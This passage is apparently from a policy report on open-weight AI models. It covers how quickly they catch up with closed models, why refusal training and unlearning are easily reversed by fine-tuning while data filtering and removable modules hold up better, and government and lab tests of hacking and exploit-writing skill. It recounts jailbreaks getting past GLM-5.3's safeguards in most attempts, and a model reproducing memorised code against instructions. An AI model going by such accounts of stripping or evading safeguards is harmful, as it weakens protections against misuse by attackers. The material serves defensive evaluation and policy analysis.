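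An effective block on distillation would probably hurt open-weight models more than Chinese AI as a whole. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that the setback would be temporary, and that independent labs would suffer most because companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of data from their own products. Most of the leading open-weight models come from three independent labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

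Closed labs may also benefit from exclusive data. Millions of people use their models for long tasks, and users' corrections and complaints show where the models failed. Interconnects suggests that closed labs could apply reinforcement learning directly to this feedback. Open-weight developers see much less of it because many of their users run the models outside the developer's own service. Other developers would find this advantage hard to copy from a published paper, and distillation would give them only the results of the training.

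The lag could also jump if a single company decided to stop releasing its weights. Without Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon's Ergo would have been the strongest open-weight model on Raschka's index in December 2026, and the lag would have been about six months instead of three.

### When frontier performance reaches a home computer

Even after the weights are public, most people can't run the largest models themselves. The memory a model needs is roughly

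*gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8*

Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. An expensive gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 44 of them just to hold the weights. One card can hold at most about 60 billion parameters at four bits each, and fewer in practice, because the model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, fits easily.

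Epoch AI's estimate that such models match the frontier within a year therefore concerns different, much smaller models. Developers often distill these from their own larger models, as Meta did with Glimmer. If the estimate still holds, a good home computer in December 2026 can run a model about as capable as Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, the best closed models of November 2025.

Epoch AI's estimate may be optimistic. It dates from August 2025, before most of the current tests of long tasks existed, and small models can look better on short questions than on work that takes hours. They can also store fewer facts, although a search tool can partly make up for this. For someone who can rent a server, these limits don't matter and the shorter lag applies.

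## Whether safeguards survive release

If a downloaded model will do what its closed counterpart refuses, a three-month lag between them gives defenders little time. Of the usual safeguards, only refusal training and data filtering stay in the weights after a download. Filtering is much harder to undo than refusal training, but some dangerous skills are hard to filter out.

### Why refusal training is shallow

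A language model picks up almost all its knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Refusal training comes near the end. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until a refusal is the most likely response to such requests. This changes whether the model answers but leaves its knowledge of subjects like chemistry or programming in place. The model gets no extra reward for forgetting a subject, and learning to refuse takes a much smaller change to its weights than erasing that knowledge would.

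The training stage that turned DeepSeek V3 into a usable assistant took less than 0.2% of its total chip time, and teaching it to refuse was only part of that stage. Someone who wants such a model to stop refusing has to reverse only that part. Once retrained, the model also answers questions that the retraining never covered, so the knowledge must already have been in the model.

AE Studio's *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) describes refusal training as "asking the model nicely not to use" its dangerous knowledge. AE Studio is a software company working on an alternative to refusal training, so it has a reason to be dismissive, but the description is fair. It also explains why jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around refusal training, keep working on closed models too.

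Some researchers have tried to go further with "unlearning", which trains a finished model to do badly on dangerous subjects. This has mostly turned out to be easy to undo as well. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods applied late in training have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one small update of the weights.

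### How often safeguards have failed in tests

In July 2026, AISI reported that safeguards had barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks. V4 Pro sometimes refused, mainly when asked to work out how a program functions without its source code, but the testers bypassed these refusals with little effort. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed the same month, found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. CAISI called its overall results on safeguards and security "mixed" because the safeguards blocked some other requests.

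When the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused no tasks in offensive hacking or in dual-use biology (work that could serve medicine or weapons), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

None of these three testers sells models, and they broadly agree about hacking. Their results mean that an attacker in mid-2026 had little need to undo refusal training, because the leading open-weight models rarely refused hacking tasks. The low refusal rate also helped defenders. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after the July break-in because Claude declined much of the analysis.

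Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3 in August. It held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai wanted these layers to distinguish attacks from bug fixing, teaching and authorised security tests. Only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights.

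That training did not hold up well when Anthropic tested it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated attacks. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards in place.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from the comparison. The test partly compares a model, GLM-5.3, with a whole service, Claude, which includes protections that no open-weight release can match. Still, an attacker choosing between the two faces the same difference.

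CAISI had published an assessment of GLM-5.3 twelve days earlier, which Fasano and colleagues cite. CAISI agrees with Anthropic that GLM-5.3 is unusually strong at hacking for an open-weight model, but it assessed capabilities and did not confirm the failure rates. The best independent support for those rates comes from tests of GLM-5.2, an earlier model, and those tests counted different things. They make Anthropic's finding believable, but the exact range has not been independently confirmed.

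### Data filtering and *Deep Ignorance*

A downloader cannot recover knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers from AISI and the non-profit lab EleutherAI, tested how far this holds. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. Some were trained on all the text, and others on a version without material that could help someone make biological weapons.

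Checking every document closely would have taken a lot of computation, so the team filtered in two stages. A program first searched for technical terms that are common in writing about biological threats and rare elsewhere. Documents with few or no matches went straight into the training data. A classifier then checked the rest and removed those that were really about dangerous biology, so that harmless articles using the same terms could stay. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

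The team then gave the models multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological threats, leaving out questions that a model could answer from clues in the wording. The filtered models did little better than guessing. Their scores on general tests did not fall, so in this case filtering removed almost no useful ability.

The team tested how long the effect of filtering would last by training the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models still showed substantial resistance to this training after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as earlier methods had withstood.

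The 300 million tokens are still only about 1/1,800 of the text the models were originally trained on, and a well-funded attacker could presumably train for longer. The attacker would also have to collect a large amount of relevant text and judge which of it was correct, and anyone who can do that needs the model's help less. Filtering is therefore a better defence against amateurs than against a state weapons programme.

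O'Brien and colleagues also confirmed filtering's main weakness, which is that the models could still use the missing information when it was put in the prompt. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's internal calculations on dangerous topics helped, but it did not stop an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the facts.

This weakness matters more now than it did in 2025, because people increasingly run models as agents that search the web by themselves. Leaving facts out of the weights achieves little if they are easy to find online, but it achieves more if they are scattered across hundreds of specialist papers and a beginner wouldn't know what to look for.

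The experiment also doesn't show whether filtering would work in a much larger model. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a model that knows far more general biology may be able to work out some of what the filter removed. And a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

Few public studies have tested filtering this way. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of the study, told Fortune that training models from scratch is too expensive and slow for most academics and non-profits. She said the large companies could easily do such research but hide how they prepare their data, partly to protect trade secrets and partly because they fear copyright claims (Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025)). OpenAI did disclose that it filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss,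 reusing filters from GPT-4o. It did not publish a comparison with an unfiltered copy, so outsiders can't tell how much the filters contributed to the result of its worst-case test, which the section on biological risk describes.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of filtering

Moonshot did publish a comparison of this kind for hacking. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it noticed that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting security flaws. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material mixed into the general data for an intermediate stage of training, and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

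It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the software's standard protections switched on. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It passed if it made the program run code of the attacker's choosing within three attempts.

A version trained without the filtering passed 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version passed 81%. Constantin reports that their predecessor, Kimi K3, passed 33%. The filtering therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. It doubled the share of failed tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker could still expect the released model to succeed on about four tasks in five.

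Maier concludes that the model's hacking skill came from broad programming data and that nobody trained it to hack on purpose. The second claim is doubtful, since the training included security tasks, even if they were meant for defenders. But the skill stayed high after Moonshot removed those tasks, which suggests that most of it came from elsewhere.

The filter could not remove whatever K3 had already learned about security, so the result does not show how well filtering out hacking material from the start of training would work. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtered all of its models' training data. A developer who did the same for hacking might get a bigger reduction, but would have to decide what to do with millions of ordinary bug reports and code discussions, many of which describe security flaws.

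Moonshot justified the release by saying that it did not want open weights to push the limits of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that defenders benefit, for example when they check old code that rarely gets a security review. Maier takes these arguments seriously but points out that Moonshot based the comparison on its own test, so outsiders can't check it. Moonshot's rule also has the same problem as the threshold Altman favours, because each new closed model raises the level of hacking skill that Moonshot would be willing to release.

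### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering means deciding what to remove before training begins. Tamper-resistant training starts from a finished model and tries to make its safeguards hard to reverse. In each round, the developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker might, and measures how much harmful skill has come back. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less next time. The training tries to minimise

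*error on useful tasks + λ × harmful skill after a simulated attack*

where λ sets how much the developer cares about resistance compared with usefulness. A high value gives a tougher model that is also worse at ordinary work.

Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published a prominent version of the method in 2024. In their own tests, the safeguards survived long fine-tuning attacks, although the model lost some general knowledge. A group led by Xiangyu Qi then found that modest changes to the attacks could defeat the protection. The developer can simulate only some attacks, and a real attacker can use others. The model may also still contain the underlying knowledge, as it does after refusal training.

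The dispute between the two groups is typical of a young field. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems, from choosing training data to tracking what people do with models after release. AISI, some of whose staff helped write the survey, recommends it as a guide. The survey finds little research on safety tools designed for open weights, and argues that developers should publish their methods and tests as well as their weights. Tamper resistance shows why this matters, because its inventors' results looked good until other people could attack the same models.

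### Knowledge in removable parts

Modular training is a compromise between teaching a model dangerous material and leaving it out. The developer lets the model learn the material but confines that knowledge to a part of the model that can be removed before release. AE Studio and Anthropic published one such method, GRAM ("gradient-routed auxiliary modules"), in the summer of 2026. Amodei mentioned this research in his reply to the open letter.

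GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer of the model and divides them into modules, one for each sensitive subject. The model learns from ordinary text in the usual way. Anthropic explains that when the model trains on virology text, it can use all its general knowledge to predict the next word, but only the virology module learns from the result, while the general weights stay frozen. During ordinary training, the developer also occasionally switches on a random module so that the model works well with or without it.

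After training, the developer can delete any module. The experiments used four modules, covering subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Each could be kept or deleted, so a single training run produced 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. Data filtering would have needed a separate run for each version. A developer could publish the version with no modules and give vetted scientists API access to a fuller one.

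*Anthropic Develops GRAM* (2026) reports that, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering the training data did, with no loss in general performance. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports that GRAM did better than filtering when only some of the sensitive text was labelled. In practice labels will always be incomplete, because nobody can check trillions of tokens by hand. A filter lets the unlabelled text through, and the whole model learns from it. With GRAM, a module already good at virology probably absorbs some of the content of that text, leaving less for the general weights to learn.

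An earlier, similar method also did well against fine-tuning. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) confined biology knowledge to removable parts of a small model. After they removed those parts, an attacker needed about seven times as many training steps to restore the knowledge as with a standard unlearning method.

Modular training shares the weaknesses of filtering. Nobody can switch a deleted module back on, but a downloader can still put the missing facts in the prompt or train the model on them. Deleting a module barely reduces measured general ability, but it makes the model less useful to people who need the removed subject. For example, a vaccine researcher in a country without access to the vetted version would have a model that is poor at virology.

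Roland and colleagues also found that larger models were still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects. That may be because a model with more general knowledge can infer more of what is missing. Kimi K3 has 560 times as many parameters as the largest model they tested, so the problem could be much bigger at the frontier. Roland and colleagues call the research preliminary, and Anthropic has not used it in its products.

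### What a developer can leave out

A capability is easiest to leave out of a model when it depends on particular facts, a filter can recognise the documents containing them, and few other tasks require them. Detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous fits this description fairly well. It comes mostly from a specialised literature, and a model can write software or explain school biology without it.

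Filtering is harder in chemistry. A developer can filter out recipes for nerve agents, but a model that can reason like a trained chemist can still work out a good deal about poisons and explosives from general principles, and may be able to reconstruct some of the instructions that were removed.

Hacking is the hardest case, because much of it is the same work as programming. To fix a bug, a model has to read code, notice what could go wrong and predict how the program will behave with unexpected input. An attacker does the same but exploits the bug instead of fixing it. Even a perfect filter for texts about hacking would leave those skills in place.

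Developers still have some choice over how much hacking skill a model has. Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, while Moonshot removed such practice from its training. A lab can choose not to train a model for hacking, and GRAM's cybersecurity module suggests it could also remove some specialised knowledge. But Moonshot's 81% is the best public measure so far of the hacking skill that remains in a strong programming model after a developer tries to limit it. A developer who wanted a much lower figure would probably have to accept a model that is worse at programming or keep the weights private.

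## Cyberattack and cyberdefence with open-weight models

Hacking skill tends to come with programming skill, so every strong open-weight model gives some hacking ability to both attackers and defenders. Someone attacking a network usually finds a flaw in some software, writes an exploit that uses the flaw to take control of a machine, and then moves through the network to reach something worth stealing or breaking. Testers measure these three skills separately, and open-weight models are closer to the frontier in some than in others.

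### Government tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

In July 2026 AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models. Part of the test consists of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography. AISI grades each task by the experience a person would need to solve it. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task.

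At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

The other part is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. A model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a 32-step attack by itself, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled, and got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier of hacking even then.

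The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus, but repetition helps only if the model has some chance of succeeding.

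AISI lists several limits. The simulated network has no staff defending it and no security software, and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms. When a model stalls, AISI can't tell whether it lacks a hacking skill or has lost track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it has probably underestimated them slightly. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the result did not show how soon an open-weight model would repeat the large jump those two had made.

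CAISI agreed about GLM-5.2, rating its hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and its overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together before its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The agencies concluded that K3 can attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone tells it to and gives it initial access to it.

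They also used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and writes the most powerful exploit it can. It earns up to 16 points, depending on how much control the exploit gains. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code they like.

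K3 scored 32% of the available points and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. The agencies tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, so the scores compare the models' abilities. An ordinary customer of a closed model would have got less help than these scores suggest.

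### GLM-5.3 and the exploit tests

By the end of August, GLM-5.3 had overtaken K3 at writing exploits. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, the strongest of Anthropic's restricted models. In another test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack tasks in two hours and 130 in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. With the extra four hours, GLM-5.3 completed only 25 more tasks, against 66 more for Mythos 5, which suggests that GLM-5.3 runs out of workable approaches sooner.

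CAISI published an assessment on 17 September that called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October with an evaluation that shows how easily testers can miss a skill. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 points out of 16, below GLM-5.2's score. According to the logs, the model had submitted nothing for marking in 32 of the 41 tasks. The average rose to 8.34 after the institute changed three settings, which mostly controlled how the testing software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it.

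| ExploitBench test of GLM-5.3 | Conditions | Average out of 16 | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, original settings | One attempt per task | 0.61 | 3.8% |
| Japan's institute, revised settings | One attempt per task | 8.34 | 52.1% |
| Z.ai | Developer's own test | 8.70 | 54.4% |
| CAISI | Best of three attempts | about 9.8 | about 61% |

With the revised settings, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven flaws. The whole test cost about $679, or less than $17 a task. The institute sensibly concluded from its false start that a low score doesn't prove an open-weight model lacks a skill. Attackers can change the settings, tools and instructions as often as they like.

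Anthropic's test gave the most worrying result. Fasano and colleagues obtained working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts with GLM-5.3 (12%) and 56 with Mythos Preview (14%), a difference small enough to be chance. In April, Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview dangerous enough to restrict it to selected defenders. Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which did nearly as well on this test.

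None of these exploits would be enough to take over a fully protected computer. ExploitBench runs V8 by itself, without the browser's other protections, such as the sandbox that confines harmful code. The flaws are also public, so a model's training data may include descriptions of them or even exploits for them.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on whole attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The scenarios draw on real incidents and require the model to choose a route of attack, coordinate several machines and recover from failed attempts. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading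 models.

Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, which makes the planted change easier to spot. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular told it not to. Scores for finding flaws in well-known software may therefore overstate how well a model would do on a company's private code.

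### Why the estimates of the lag differ

In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored as high on cyber tasks as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research measures the tasks a model can manage by how long they would take a person. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus estimates the lag at 5.7 months, based on 291 tasks. The length of task that models can manage has also doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, so by this measure open-weight models can manage tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

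| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| CAISI, several benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, exploits | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | 4–5 months |
| Epoch AI, combined index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |

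Much of the disagreement comes from testing different skills. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, beating Claude Fable 5. CyberGym tests the ability to find flaws, which Z.ai had trained the model to do. But SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it did worse than Western models on other security and programming tests. Epoch AI's index combines about fifteen benchmarks, so a model with uneven skills ranks lower on it than on its best test. The lag is also longer for long attacks than for short tasks, as it is in other kinds of work.

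Mythos Preview makes it even harder to compare open-weight and closed models, because it was about seven months ahead of the trend in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*. After such a jump, a small difference in an open-weight model's score can change the estimated lag by months, since it can determine whether the model matches closed models from just before the jump or just after it.

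Test results also depend on how much computation a model is allowed to use. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3-Codex could manage tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Testing with a small token budget will lower every model's rating, and the ranking can change if some models make better use of a large budget than others.

CAISI deals with mixed results by placing models on a common scale, much like the ratings of chess players. On this scale, every 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten:

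*ratio of the odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)*

If one model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, a model rated 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance. Precise ratings require many tests, and the agencies could rate Kimi K3 only roughly because they had a single benchmark.

Overall, a lag of four to seven months is a reasonable estimate for the summer and autumn of 2026. All these tests predate the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag may have shortened since.

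### What attackers have done so far

The best-documented AI-assisted cyberattacks involve closed models. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to break into at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November, it reported that a Chinese state-backed group had directed Claude against about 30 targets and got into a few of them, with Claude doing 80–90% of the work. Anthropic found both campaigns by monitoring use of its models and banned the accounts. These cases show that safeguards on closed models also fail, but that the developer can detect misuse and intervene.

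Investigators have also caught people misusing open-weight models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malicious software, emailed to government officials, that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to generate its commands. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group run by Russian military intelligence. A programmer could have written the simple commands in advance, so the model added little. Investigators could identify the model because the software contacted a copy hosted online. If the attackers had run Qwen on their own server, investigators might never have learned which model they used.

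Renting or buying a server may not be much of an obstacle for criminals. 日本時事新聞 mentions a reported case in which attackers installed an open-weight model on cloud computers they had taken over. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to gain a great deal from running capable models privately, because a model that can act as an agent helps with many stages of an attack. One person could manage a team of hacking agents that break in, stay hidden and spread through a victim's network. GLM-5.2 also cost about half as much to run as the closed models it rivalled, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

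There is much less evidence of actual harm than these warnings suggest. Fasano and colleagues concluded on 29 September that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious people could do. A week later, Lambert replied that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. The major reports on GLM-5.3 that followed in October, from Epoch AI, Irregular and Japan's institute, describe tests rather than criminal attacks.

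Lambert's point counts for something, but how much it counts depends on how likely an attribution would have been. A rough estimate is

*expected public attributions = serious attacks × share discovered so far × share in which investigators name the model*

Suppose attackers had used GLM-5.3 in 20 serious attacks, victims had discovered half of them, and investigators could name the model in one out of 20 discovered cases. These numbers are guesses, but they give an expected 0.5 attributions and about a 60% chance of none. With 200 attacks, the expected number would be five, and the chance of none would be less than 1%. The lack of attributions is therefore reasonable evidence against a large number of attacks with GLM-5.3, but not against a handful.

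Lambert was also writing only about six weeks after the weights came out. Victims often take longer than that to notice an intrusion, and investigators may need months more. Even when investigators can tell that an attack was automated, as in the reported attack on Taiwan's government, they can't tell from its speed and pattern whether the attackers used an open-weight model. To estimate marginal risk, they would need to know which model the attackers used and whether the attackers could have done the same with a closed model or ordinary tools.

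The total damage from cyberattacks is a better indicator because measuring it doesn't require identifying the model attackers used. A sharp rise in attacks on small organisations some months after a model's release would be a warning sign, though other causes would be hard to rule out.

### What defenders gain

Z.ai said that its open-weight model GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 security flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. SC Media reports that some of the flaws were about 40 years old. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) says such models could give companies a cheaper way to look for weaknesses.

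The figure of 2,436 comes from the developer and counts reported flaws, so it gives little indication of how many have been fixed. noze cites a result in the CyberGym paper, where people sorted through 759 crashes by hand and confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws. A small volunteer project may not have time to do that, even if the model costs almost nothing to run. An attacker has less sorting to do, because one working exploit may be enough.

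Closed models can also help defenders without a public release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues say these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. This gave them a head start of several months, which releasing the weights publicly could not have done, but defenders outside the programme had to wait.

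The July break-in at Hugging Face, described earlier, shows what can go wrong with that arrangement. Closed models did the harm, and Claude's safeguards then hindered Hugging Face, which turned to GLM-5.2 instead.

Giving vetted defenders access to a model without cyber safeguards could have solved the problem if the arrangement had been in place beforehand. Anthropic already offers Mythos to vetted organisations on these terms, according to Baptista and Chen, and Z.ai planned similar access to GLM-5.3's most sensitive functions. But few victims will have joined such a programme before they need it. The incident is therefore a good argument for making capable open-weight models available, but a weaker one for publishing the newest models immediately, since GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being about four months behind closed models at cyber tasks.

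Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes the most hopeful case for defenders. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows about it. Until now, Mozilla says, the makers of well-protected software aimed only to make such flaws so expensive to exploit that very few attackers could afford them. With AI, its Firefox team found and fixed so many flaws that Mozilla now believes "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". Mozilla reasons that a program contains a limited number of flaws, so a team that finds them faster than it adds new ones will eventually leave attackers with little to use. This could work for Firefox, which has a paid security team and updates itself, but it is less likely to work for software whose maker has gone out of business.

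### The race between fixes and exploits

A software flaw can stay dangerous after its developer has fixed it, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not installed the fix. In the past, scarce experts needed days or weeks to work out an exploit from a fix. WannaCry, which hit hospitals and companies around the world in 2017, came 59 days after Microsoft had released the fix. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws.

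Counting both times from the moment the fix becomes public, users are exposed for

*exposure = time until they install the fix − time until attackers have a working exploit*

Firefox publishes fixes in its open code before it ships them to users. For the fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median wait was 19 days. If attackers need 30 days to turn a published fix into a working attack, someone who updates promptly gets the fix 11 days before the attack is ready, but if attackers need only 12 hours, the same person is exposed for 18 and a half days.

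AI models can turn security fixes into working exploits within hours. In June 2026 Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, gave several Claude models 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 wrote two. The team also tested the models on 21 flaws in the core of Windows, whose source code is secret, so the models had to work from the finished program. Mythos Preview exploited eight of these flaws to take full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of enrolled computers.

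These were Anthropic's own models with the safeguards off, and the Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine by itself. By late October, an open-weight model could do similar work. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that had been published but not yet shipped into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The exploits needed only a single click from the victim.

An attacker with an exploit still has to choose victims, get the exploit to them and avoid detection. But developing the exploit, which used to require rare expertise, is now cheap enough for an ordinary criminal group.

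Software makers can close some of the gap by shipping fixes sooner. Mozilla now releases Firefox's small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. If fixes are ready at random times during the week, the average wait falls from 19 days to three or four, which is still several times longer than a model takes. Makers can also remove the source of many flaws by rewriting old code in languages that prevent the most common memory errors. That takes years, although AI can help.

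### When wide access helps defence more than attack

Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more depends above all on how quickly fixes reach the machines that need them. A model can help a maintainer find a flaw and write a fix in an afternoon, but a hospital's scanners stay vulnerable until the hospital restarts them to apply it. The table lists this condition and some others.

| Condition | Helps defence more | Helps attack more |
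|---|---|---|
| Installing fixes | Updates install themselves within days | Updates wait for a maintenance window or never come |
| Maintenance | A paid team scans its code before each release | Nobody maintains the software any more |
| Checking reports | Staff can confirm and repair what the model finds | Reports pile up unread |
| Publishing fixes | The fix reaches users as soon as it is public | The fix is public for weeks before users get it |
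| Other models available | Defenders have no access to a good closed model | Defenders have a better closed model that refuses attackers |

A large software company meets most of the conditions for defence. It can scan its own code before anyone else sees it, and its products mostly update themselves. Industrial controllers and medical devices meet few of them. Their makers often lock the software, and their operators can take them offline only at set times. Xiao and colleagues point out that flaws with published fixes have historically done the most harm to systems like these, which become easier targets as exploits get cheaper.

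The last row of the table is the hardest for supporters of immediate release. Kapoor and colleagues' low 2024 estimate of marginal risk depended on it. A new open-weight model adds little for a defender who already uses a stronger closed model, but a lot for an attacker whose requests the closed model keeps refusing. Many defenders lack access to a stronger closed model, as Hugging Face did in July, and an open-weight model may be the only good tool they can get quickly.

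Defenders with access to the closed model can use the lag of four to seven months to look for flaws that an open-weight model will soon be able to find, but this helps only if they also install the fixes in that time. That is easily long enough to update a browser, but often too short for a controller that its operator updates once a year.

A commentary published by the security site Lawfare argues that keeping dangerous models away from attackers is "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and concentrate on securing government and private systems. This is good advice for capabilities that open-weight models already have. Delaying the release of a stronger model can still help, because attackers who get it later will find fewer unprotected systems if defenders have used the time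 to install fixes. If they haven't, the delay only keeps a useful tool from other defenders.

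## Biological risk from open-weight models

Few defences against a biological attack can be deployed as quickly as a software update, and a pandemic could kill far more people than any cyberattack has so far. But an attacker has to make a biological weapon in a laboratory, from materials that no model can supply.

### What a model can and cannot supply

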